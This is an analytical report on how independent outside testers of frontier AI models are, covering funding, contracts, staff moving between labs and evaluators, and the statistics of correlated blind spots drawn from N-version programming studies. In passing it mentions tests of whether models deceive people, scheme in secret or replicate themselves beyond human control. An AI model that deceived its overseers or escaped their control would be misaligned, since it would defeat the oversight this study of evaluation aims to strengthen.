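# Shared personnel, methods and tools between AI labs and outside testers

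## Who tests AI models from outside, and what their independence means

Companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, test new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. They often let other bodies test the models too, such as government institutes, non-profit research groups and hired security firms. As with a financial audit, an outsider may catch problems that the company missed or would rather not report. In this report, "developers" are the companies that train the models, and an "outside tester" is any other body that tests their models or safeguards.

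Arguments about whether outside testers are independent usually start with money, for good reason, but a tester can take no money from a developer and still employ its former staff, run the same software, use the same AI model to grade answers and have the same ideas about how AI could do harm. Two organisations with this much in common may both test a model in good faith and miss the same fault. A fault is a correlated blind spot when, because of shared causes, one tester is more likely to miss it if the other does. Sharing is also a large part of how testers become competent, and it lets people compare one result with another.

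In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea, and President Trump encouraged AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator as part of a voluntary accord. CNBC pointed out in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

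### The outside testers

Some outside testers belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models since its first year, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The institute argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside testers often have legitimacy because they have no conflict of interest, and that a state tester can also draw on national security information. It also said the science was too young for a test to certify a model as safe. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce and formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Under its old name, the American institute made an agreement with a private company, Scale AI, to do some of the testing. Scale explained in *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* that developers could test with Scale and then choose whether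 to share the results with the institute.

Small research groups, most of them non-profits, also test models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own, and examines whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people they work for. Transluce is a research non-profit whose head of governance also chairs an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit that has pushed for laws on outside verification, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the whole field of outside testing has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

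Contractors test for a fee. Irregular, a security company, builds and runs tests of AI models' hacking ability for developers. Accenture, the consulting firm, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, which is called embedded assessment.

Legal form is a poor guide to who depends on whom. Apollo Research charges developers for its work, much like a contractor. The UK institute is listed among METR's funders and also works with METR as a partner, so outside testers have ties to each other as well as to developers.

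### What a test consists of

A test has five parts. To illustrate them, suppose the worry is that an amateur criminal could use a model to break into a company's network.

Testing starts with a threat model, which is a stated account of who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what consequence. The AI Security Institute, which uses the term "risk model", bases practical decisions about its tests on it. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and testers can take them from recorded sessions with real beginners.

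A common format in cyber testing is "capture the flag", in which the model has to find something that the testers hid in a target computer system. The institute found that performance varied greatly between branches of hacking, so a poor score in one branch is weak evidence about the others. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a stand-in task and have to show that it is a good stand-in.

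An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, runs it and records the result. The UK institute wrote a harness called Inspect and released it as open source, and METR built its own platform, Hawk, on top of Inspect. A poor harness can make a strong model look weak, since models do better with good prompts, suitable tools and a chance to recover from errors. The institute admitted that it was a long way from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a determined user might.

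Testers then need a way to mark the answers. A simple program can check whether the model found the flag. For open-ended questions, testers often use an automated grader, a second AI model that scores each answer against a rubric. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. The network, which links the institutes of nine countries and the European Union, also warns that deciding to automate leads testers to favour whatever a machine can easily mark.

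The last step is interpretation. A score of 40 per cent on a set of hacking tasks means very little until someone compares it with the scores of people or earlier models and decides what score would indicate a real danger. The UK institute says it aims to set such thresholds before it sees the results.

A tester can make all five parts itself or take any of them from elsewhere. The network advises most outside testers, who are often short of resources, to start by surveying public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of tasks. Many of these benchmarks come installed with Inspect. This is sensible advice for a new tester, but it also means that many separate tests will use the same questions on the same models.

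### Four kinds of independence

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independent evaluation as evaluation in which testers can use their own judgement about methods and meaning, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. They add that the tester must be able to run and repeat its tests, and to keep going over time. That is a good definition, but it bundles together things that come apart in practice. For the problem of shared blind spots it helps to split it four ways:

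1. Financial independence: the tester has no payment, equity or other material interest that depends on the developer.
2. Contractual independence: the tester's agreement with the developer lets it see enough, for long enough, and publish what it finds without the developer's consent.
3. Independence of career: the people who do the test have not worked for the developer, do not expect to, and have no close ties to people who do.
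4. Independence of judgement: the tester chooses its questions, methods and conclusions without taking them over from the developer.

METR's history shows how a tester's contractual independence can be limited. In an early clarification, METR asked people not to say that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. OpenAI had not let METR fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular purpose) or given it the version that was later released. OpenAI reviewed a later METR report on the company's technology. Lucas Sato of METR listed some of the material removed, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions or tone.

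The terms had improved by 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information, and none of them had the right to approve the public report. Each company could still withdraw without anyone announcing it, and could redact its own non-public information. METR said that, as a result, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stood by its conclusions. Outsiders cannot fully check such terms, because METR sorts information on subjects including its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed (*How we protect confidential information*,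 2026).

Contracts also set how much time testers get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the model Astra before its public release, and disclosed that it got four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio made that disclosure, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice is common. The UK institute estimates that a quick automated round takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that a thorough one with expert attackers and human trials takes several weeks. The usual notice therefore leaves time for little more than the automated round. Testers with so little time will be tempted to reuse existing tasks and software, which is one way a contract that grants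 testers little can weaken their independence of judgement.

A tester can avoid the contract entirely only when it can get the model without asking the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks twelve of them "Partnership". The other three cover Chinese models, from the company DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen family, which their developers published for anyone to download.

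Money, contracts and careers mostly affect whether a tester would want to play down a fault, and whether it could see the fault and speak about it. Independence of judgement affects whether the tester would think to look for the fault at all. A tester can disclose a payment, and an employee with shares in a developer can stand aside from a test, but testers cannot declare a gap in their thinking that they don't know about.

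Adan and colleagues separate authority over a test's framework (what counts as harm, which metrics and automated scorers to use, how to analyse the results) from authority over its content, such as individual tasks. In a joint exercise of the network's institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, a real concern of its own, but the institutes leading the exercise ran those tasks and scored them with their own instruments. The automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice its errors in those languages had the least control over how it was done.

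The UK institute clearly exercised its own judgment in July 2025, when it published a critique of "scheming evaluations", test scenarios that researchers use to find out whether a model will secretly misbehave. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute objected to anecdotal evidence, missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretation. Anthropic had produced some of the best-known scheming evaluations. The institute disputed the method itself, which goes much further than rerunning a test and getting a different result.

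### Hard cases

METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free access to models and "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which developers meter and sell the use of a model), which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Donors fund it, with a small addition from a contract with the European AI Office. By its own account, METR has taken no funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its published conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

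That is not quite financial independence on the definition above, since free tokens are worth money and the developer can stop them. Adan and colleagues similarly count a philanthropic grant as under the tester's control for as long as it runs, but a provider's credits as only partly so. METR has disclosed, as NPR reported, that free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Of the two, the free use probably matters less. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised 71 million dollars in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. It could presumably buy a lot of tokens with that money, but not access to a model that a developer has decided not to show.

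METR is another unpaid tester that employs people who used to work for the developers. El Destape reports that they include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has attacked METR's links to people and investors around Anthropic. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some of the people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. METR is not independent of the developers in its staff's careers and does not claim to be, but it is much less clear how this affects its judgement. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told TIME for *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and that she left partly because she thought the field needed a neutral tester. A former employee may be soft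 on old colleagues or hard on them, and may know exactly where the weak points are. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have careers that crossed with the developers'. To find out whether such a tester shares the developer's blind spots, one has to check who wrote the threat model, where the tasks came from, and whether the tester ever measured something that the developer had not thought to measure.

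Apollo Research is a paid tester with its own methods. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should receive fair market value, as in established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates, and removes from an evaluation anyone with a financial interest in the company being evaluated. These rules address the crudest pressures but not the ordinary wish to be hired again, so Apollo Research is not financially independent in the strict sense. Yet if it designs its own scenarios and draws its own conclusions, it may well find faults that an unpaid tester with borrowed tasks would miss. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes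 that developers pay into a common fund instead.

Accenture's work at Anthropic is a harder version of the same case. Its embedded evaluators may see more than almost any outsider before them, but another part of the firm works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, which gives Accenture a commercial interest in their success. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict. The evaluators have some contractual independence, at least in the sense of wide access, but we can't tell from that or from the commercial interest what they will think to look for.

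In the reverse case, a state institute runs the developer's own test. Taxpayers fund the institute, it owes the developer nothing, and its staff may never have worked in the industry. It repeats the test and gets the same score. This check is useful because it would expose a developer that had misreported its results or made a mistake in running the software. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls this use of outside assessment "confirmation". It distinguishes confirmation from "robustness", which means using independent methods, and from supplementing the developer's expertise. Adan and colleagues use the term "execution without design" for joint exercises in which some institutes ran tests that other institutes had designed, but the same reasoning applies when the developer designs the test. If the threat model leaves out a route to harm, or the grader marks a dangerous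 answer as harmless, the institute will reproduce the error.

So a tester paid by an AI lab can exercise more independent judgement than one funded independently. Independence standards and laws mostly address payment, access and disclosure, because these are easier to regulate. They leave open how much a second test adds if its designers think like those who designed the first, which is the most important question for faults nobody has found yet. Part of the answer can be calculated.

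## How shared assumptions reduce the value of a second test

The argument that a financially independent tester may still add little to a developer's own tests has three premises:

1. A second test of a model adds assurance to the extent that it catches faults the first test missed.
2. Testers who share people, tools or threat models tend to miss the same faults.
3. They can do so without any payment between them and without bad faith.

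It follows that financial independence is not enough, though it may still be necessary.

The first premise is true almost by definition, but only for assurance about faults that nobody has found yet. Rerunning the developer's test instead gives assurance about the developer's honesty. The most important evidence here is what outside testers found after developers had run their own tests, which this report describes later.

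The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which could be false. Two testers might run the same software and overlook different things. The later evidence on this premise covers staff moving between developers and testers, the software and AI graders that both sides use, the 2026 breaches during cyber tests at a contractor that several developers used, and the threat models behind the tests. The cleanest evidence for the third premise is a 1980s experiment in which students with no stake in one another's work made the same mistakes. Auditing, credit rating and aircraft certification have much longer records, but financial interests and a shared outlook often occur together in those fields, so it is hard to tell which caused the harm.

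### Two testers who each miss a fifth of the faults

A test's miss rate is the share of faults that it fails to detect. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and a developer and an outside tester each have a miss rate of 20 per cent. The developer finds 80. If the outside tester's misses are independent of the developer's, it finds 16 of the remaining 20, and both miss the other four (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

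Now suppose that the misses are related. Score each fault 1 if a tester misses it and 0 if the tester finds it, and let r be the correlation between the two testers' scores: 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if both testers miss exactly the same faults. Each tester's scores have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the share of faults that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16r

At r = 0.5, both testers miss 12 per cent of the faults. The outside tester finds only eight of the 20 that the developer missed, half as many as at r = 0, and at r = 1 it finds none. Yet in every case it finds 80 of the 100 faults when it works alone, so nobody could detect the difference from its accuracy.

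The correlation can also be negative. In this example it can go as low as −0.25, at which point the outside tester finds everything the developer missed.

The formula takes r as given, but testers could not bring r down to zero just by keeping apart. Engineers of safety-critical software once hoped that separating their programmers would achieve this, and it failed for a reason unrelated to contact between people.

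### Why testers who never speak still miss the same faults

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the output that most of them produce is used. The idea dates from 1978, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models make programs easy to write. The method is meant to work because teams working separately should make different mistakes, so the majority should nearly always be right.

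Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, found the flaw in this. They gave each input a number, which later writers call its difficulty: the proportion of all programmers whose programs would fail on it. Pick two programmers at random and keep them apart. On an input with difficulty 0.3, both programs fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3. To get the overall rate of joint failure, one averages these squares over all inputs, and the average of the squares is the square of the average plus the variance:

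P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They compared the situation to tossing two coins under varying conditions. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under the other with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of 25, because the same condition affects both coins.

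Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to the search for faults. Difficulty now belongs to a fault: it is the probability that one application of a test misses it. Suppose that 80 per cent of a model's faults are easy, so that a tester misses each with probability 0.05, and 20 per cent are hard, so that a tester misses each with probability 0.8. The overall miss rate is 20 per cent, as before (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8). Two testers who use this method and never speak will both miss

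0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13

or 13 per cent of the faults, more than three times the 4 per cent that independence would give. If the first tester has missed a fault, it is probably a hard one, so the second tester will probably miss it too. Almost all the faults that escape both are hard. In terms of the earlier formula, r is about 0.56, and the testers have had no contact at all.

Further testers of the same kind help only slowly. It takes eight of them to get below the 4 per cent that two independent testers would have reached. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a comparable case for programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, a vote of five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With a spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee considered realistic, it took 17 programs to reach that level.

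They also showed that adding programs can make a vote less reliable when, on some inputs, more than half of all programmers' programs fail. Outside testers avoid this problem because they don't vote. A single tester that finds a fault and reports it is enough, so an extra test can never raise the share of faults that everyone misses. But it can mislead people about that share. A government that treats two clean reports as independent will think that 4 per cent of the faults remain when 13 per cent do.

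So far, the two testers have shared only a method. Littlewood and colleagues assume that, for any given fault, the two attempts to find it are independent, like two throws of the same loaded die. Shared tools can make that assumption false. If both testers run the same evaluation harness and a bug in it hides a fault, both will miss that fault. This is a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes several checks fail at once. It also happens in hardware. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. If every miss in the example had a shared cause like this, both testers would miss the same 20 per cent, and the second test would add nothing.

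### What a different method adds

The same literature offers a remedy, which is for the teams to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered this case, where an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. The rate at which two teams both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both methods. The covariance can be zero or even negative, and when it is negative, the teams fail together less often than independence would predict.

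The first tester in the table is the same as in the example above, but the second varies. "Easy" and "hard" refer to difficulty for the first tester.

| Second tester | Misses, easy faults | Misses, hard faults | Misses overall | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same method | 5% | 80% | 20% | 13% |
| Misses every kind of fault equally often | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Strong where the first tester is weak | 22.5% | 10% | 20% | 2.5% |
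| Misses every kind equally often, much less skilled | 65% | 65% | 65% | 13% |

The first three testers are equally good on their own, but the share of faults left over varies by a factor of five. I would show the last row to anyone choosing a tester by reputation.

A tester that misses nearly two thirds of all problems, but is equally likely to miss any of them, adds exactly as much to a first expert's test as a second expert who works like the first.

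That row also implies that if cutting a tester off from the developers' know-how pushed its miss rate above 65 per cent, sharing would be the better choice despite the overlap in blind spots. This could easily happen in AI testing, because a tester who has never learned to build a good harness may miss most of a model's dangerous abilities. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which inexperienced testers will probably raise more often.

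Littlewood and colleagues conceded that the negative covariance in the third row may be unlikely in practice for separately written programs. They found it more plausible that deliberate variety would help in the search for faults, because people can choose methods for different targets. A set of automated hacking tasks and a week of unrestricted attacks by human experts would be a natural pair to try.

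Testing teams with different staff can still use the same method. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) distinguish between differences in how people work, what they produce, and when their products fail, and only the last of these protects anyone. Two testers could have separate offices and write separate tasks, yet miss the same faults because both started from the same account of the danger. Teams that never meet can also influence each other indirectly, for instance when one team finds a mistake in the shared specification and managers send the correction to every team.

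Separation also has a drawback, and aircraft makers disagreed about whether to accept it. Airbus used separately written software in the A320 and its successors. Boeing decided against it for the 777, reasoning that it would restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that this communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. A tester who is not allowed to talk to a developer's staff similarly risks misunderstanding what the system is for.

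All these figures count every fault equally, so they measure danger poorly. Littlewood and colleagues therefore repeat their calculation with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail. For AI models, the weight would also have to include how much harm the fault could do. A second test can have a low miss rate and still hardly reduce the danger if it finds dozens of trivial faults but misses the one that helps somebody build a weapon.

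### How many independent testers a panel is worth

Statisticians have a compact way to express the loss from correlation. Suppose that each of n testers gives a model a risk score and that a regulator takes the average. If the testers' errors are independent and each has variance v, the average has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The panel is then only as precise as a smaller panel of independent testers, whose size is

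n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, two testers are worth 1.33 independent ones, five are worth 1.67 and ten are worth 1.82. The panel never reaches the value of two independent testers, however many the regulator adds.

This formula holds only if all the testers are equally precise, every pair has the same correlation, and the errors average out to zero. It also applies to averaging scores, which is a different task from catching faults. By this formula, the eight testers in the Eckhardt-Lee example are worth only 1.6 independent ones, yet together they miss about 3 per cent of the faults, while two of them miss 13 per cent. The formula can also overstate the value of extra testers. If a route to harm is missing from every tester's threat model, all of them will miss it, however many there are.

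Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, because the chance of a shared error varies from input to input. The same doubt applies to the r in 0.04 + 0.16r. It is useful for showing how quickly overlap reduces the value of a second test, but one value of r for a pair of testers can't be expected to hold for every kind of fault.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

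The best-known test of the independence assumption is an experiment Knight and Leveson published in 1986. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated cases, so that the entry test would not filter the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

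Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed. If the failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 shared failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

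Programs written on opposite sides of the country could still fail on the same cases. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. By chance, they would be expected to share less than one failure. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that other programs also had.

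Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. The specification was clear on this point, and Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor grasp of geometry. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

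The same mistake did not always lead to the same failures, however. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers, but this fault made programs fail together only eight times. Faults that looked unrelated, in different parts of different programs, often caused failures on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later examined this puzzle. For AI testing, this means that comparing two testers' tasks or code is not enough to show that they would miss different faults, because they may miss the same fault for different reasons.

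About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. Another is that ordinary testing removes individual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, the faults that remain after a developer's own tests are the ones a like-minded outside tester is most likely to miss.

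Redundancy still helped a great deal, though far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. According to figures the researchers gave later, an average single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and an average group of three, deciding by vote, failed on about 40. Independent failures would have put the group's figure at about one.

### The dispute over the experiment

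Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, rejected these results, as did several of his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length, but it gives only Knight and Leveson's side of the dispute. The critics thought the programming had been casual, the entry test of 200 cases far too small, and the task too short to allow much variety. They also pointed out that students had done the work alone as a class project. The critics' own experiment, with six programs in six languages, had turned up only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

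Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than any for which the Los Angeles group had published failure rates. In one of that group's experiments, the average program failed on 27 per cent of the test cases and a vote of three programs failed on 20 per cent, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that those cases may have been unusually hard. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a vote fails when programs fail at the same time, and the Los Angeles study had not tested for that. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities used a development method close to the critics' own, and its analysts, who included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

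Knight and Leveson have much the stronger case on the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently. The critics' claim that a stricter process would reduce shared failures is more interesting, but it remained untested, as Knight and Leveson say in their reply. A stricter process can also increase shared failures. The specification in the Los Angeles study ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, so that the programs could check one another as they ran. Knight and Leveson argue that this made the designs practically identical. Standards for AI testing face the same trade-off. Prescribing the tasks, software and scoring more exactly makes it easier to compare two testers' results, but leaves the testers less room to make different mistakes.

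Knight and Leveson's experiment used student programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they limited their conclusion to the one task they had studied. Their result is strong evidence that honest people working apart can make the same mistakes, which is all the third premise needs, but it gives no estimate of r for professional testers of AI models. A study by Shimeall and Leveson, which the reply cites, is a little more relevant to testers. They compared ways of removing and tolerating faults in eight programs, and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused programs to fail together. The suggested reason is that people who write test data are prone to the same errors as people who write programs.

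Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no feasible experiment can show that separate programs fail independently. They also found the arguments for assuming independence too weak. On that view, anyone who counts two tests as independent must justify doing so.

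### Too much agreement compared with what?

Researchers have tried to measure this overlap in AI models, which often give the same wrong answers. These shared errors are a problem for testers who use one model to grade another. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the measured excess agreement between models depends heavily on two choices by the analyst.

The amount of excess agreement a study finds between models depends partly on its baseline, the agreement it expects by chance. Two models that each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Earlier studies used baselines of roughly this kind, which account for each model's accuracy, and found much more agreement than the baselines predicted. Jo and colleagues reanalysed such data, including 72 models' answers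 to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, with a baseline that also allows some questions to be harder than others. The excess shrank substantially in most cases, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The same thing happens with the two testers who miss the same 13 per cent of faults. A baseline that treats every fault alike predicts that both will miss the same 4 per cent, which leaves an excess of nine percentage points. A baseline that separates easy faults from hard ones predicts the full 13 per cent, which leaves no excess, even though the testers have not changed. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of agreement, some sufficiently complicated baseline explains all of it.

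They advise analysts choosing a baseline to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, which causes of agreement it may explain away, and then to check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. For someone relying on the tests, the share of faults left over is 13 per cent however the analyst explains the agreement, but the cause matters for the remedy. If certain faults are hard to find with every known method, separating the testers will achieve nothing and the field needs better methods. If they are hard to find only for people with a particular training and set of tools, a tester with a different background could find them now.

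The second choice is which models and questions to compare. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the excess agreement almost disappeared. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They got the same result with 40 closely related programs that predict people's incomes. Similarity is hardest to measure among the most similar models, because when they all fail the same questions, no model's answers show that the questions can be answered, and the analysis attributes the failures to difficulty.

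Shared gaps are also harder to measure among testers, because there is no complete list of faults to check their findings against. A fault that every tester missed does not appear in the data, and estimating the number of such faults from the overlap in what testers did find requires further assumptions. A comparison of the developers' safety teams with METR and the UK institute might therefore find no excess agreement even if they all had the same gaps. A more informative comparison would include testers with quite different training, such as fraud investigators, and faults discovered outside testing, such as through incidents after a model's release.

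## Staff who move between developers, government institutes and evaluators

Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI working on safety and forecasting projects before leaving in summer 2022 to found METR. TIME reported that METR began as a project called ARC Evals at the non-profit Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Jacob Hilton, who later ran the Alignment Research Center, also worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

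Government institutes have hired from developers too. On its website, the UK AI Security Institute has described its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as a former leader of OpenAI's governance team. It has also said there that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a research director, Chris Summerfield, between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, head of safety at the American institute before it was renamed, had worked at OpenAI.

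People also leave testers and other non-profits for companies that build AI. Two co-founders of Apollo Research went to Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models and wants to use its findings to design new ones. In an online discussion, a METR employee listed from memory nine people at Anthropic who had come from full-time safety jobs in universities or non-profits, and 21 who had spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The employee expected to be wrong about roughly two of the 30. The list is only loose evidence about testers, because not every non-profit in the field tests models. But if safety staff move between developers this freely, a tester that hires from one developer probably gets people with training similar to that of staff at rival developers.

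Testers also hire from each other. METR took on Ryan Greenblatt as a contractor in 2026, while he was chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and later hired him as an employee.

These cases show that people move in both directions, but not how often. Measuring that would take a count of each tester's staff by former employer, and nobody seems to have published one.

### A director removed for having worked at Anthropic

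In spring 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and left within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the administration removed him after the White House realised where he had worked. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

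His successor, Chris Fall, came from government science, having been a Department of Energy official during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months without a public explanation. The next acting director, Arvind Raman, was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he joined the Department of Commerce, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). By 8 November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

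Removing Burns reduced the career ties between the centre's leadership and the developers. If the Post's account is right, though, the motive was a quarrel with one company rather than concern that a former Anthropic researcher might overlook certain faults. The centre lost someone with inside knowledge of a developer's methods, and it moved closer to the White House. The effect on its tests is hard to judge. NDTV noted in the summer that the centre had published assessments of Chinese models but had revealed little about how it evaluates language models.

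### Four ways a career can affect a test

A former employee of a developer may still share its beliefs about which risks matter, or keep the working habits they learned there. They may hope to go back, or still own shares. They may also have friends there, or have come through the same training programme as its staff. These factors affect a test in quite different ways, though people tend to discuss them together as the "revolving door".

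Beliefs about risk are the simplest case. METR first set out to test whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, buying computing power and using it to run more copies. Barnes told TIME that METR chose this ability because the group was particularly worried about an AI system that nobody could simply turn off, and because testing for it needed less specialised expertise than, say, testing for help with biological weapons. Fifteen AI companies had promised the Biden administration to test for the same ability. METR had good reasons to start there, and no one had to pay or pressure it to do so. But when developers and testers both start from the same danger, both give other dangers less attention, a problem discussed in the section on threat models.

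Habits of method are harder to see because people rarely notice their own. Researchers learn on the job how long to keep testing a model that fails a task, which odd results to dismiss as noise, and which questions make good projects. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts before publication, and that their comments were mostly about how things would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to take on, since nobody wants to spend months on work that will never be published. A researcher who has spent years avoiding questions that could block publication might keep avoiding them at a tester that has no such reviewers. That is a guess, and Hilton recalled being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure at OpenAI. Still, experience does not protect against shared habits. In Knight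 and Leveson's experiment, the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Judging by staff numbers, the hope of a job at a developer could be a strong incentive for people who work at outside evaluators. In a post reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed a petition on pacing AI development made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The evaluator METR had 20 employees in early 2024. It has grown since, but most jobs for someone who knows how to test these models will be at the companies that make them.

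Developers also pay well. Transformer put the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student at about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Many testers recruit from the same universities as developers, so they compete for the same people. METR's recent fundraising should help it compete, but as a non-profit it cannot offer shares that might multiply in value. A tester's employee who owns shares in a developer has a more direct interest, because a damaging report could lower the value of those shares.

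A tester who hopes to work for a developer might try to impress it by finding a serious fault rather than being lenient, since developers presumably want to hire people who are good at finding faults. The next section examines better evidence on how job prospects affect scrutiny, from auditors who join their former clients.

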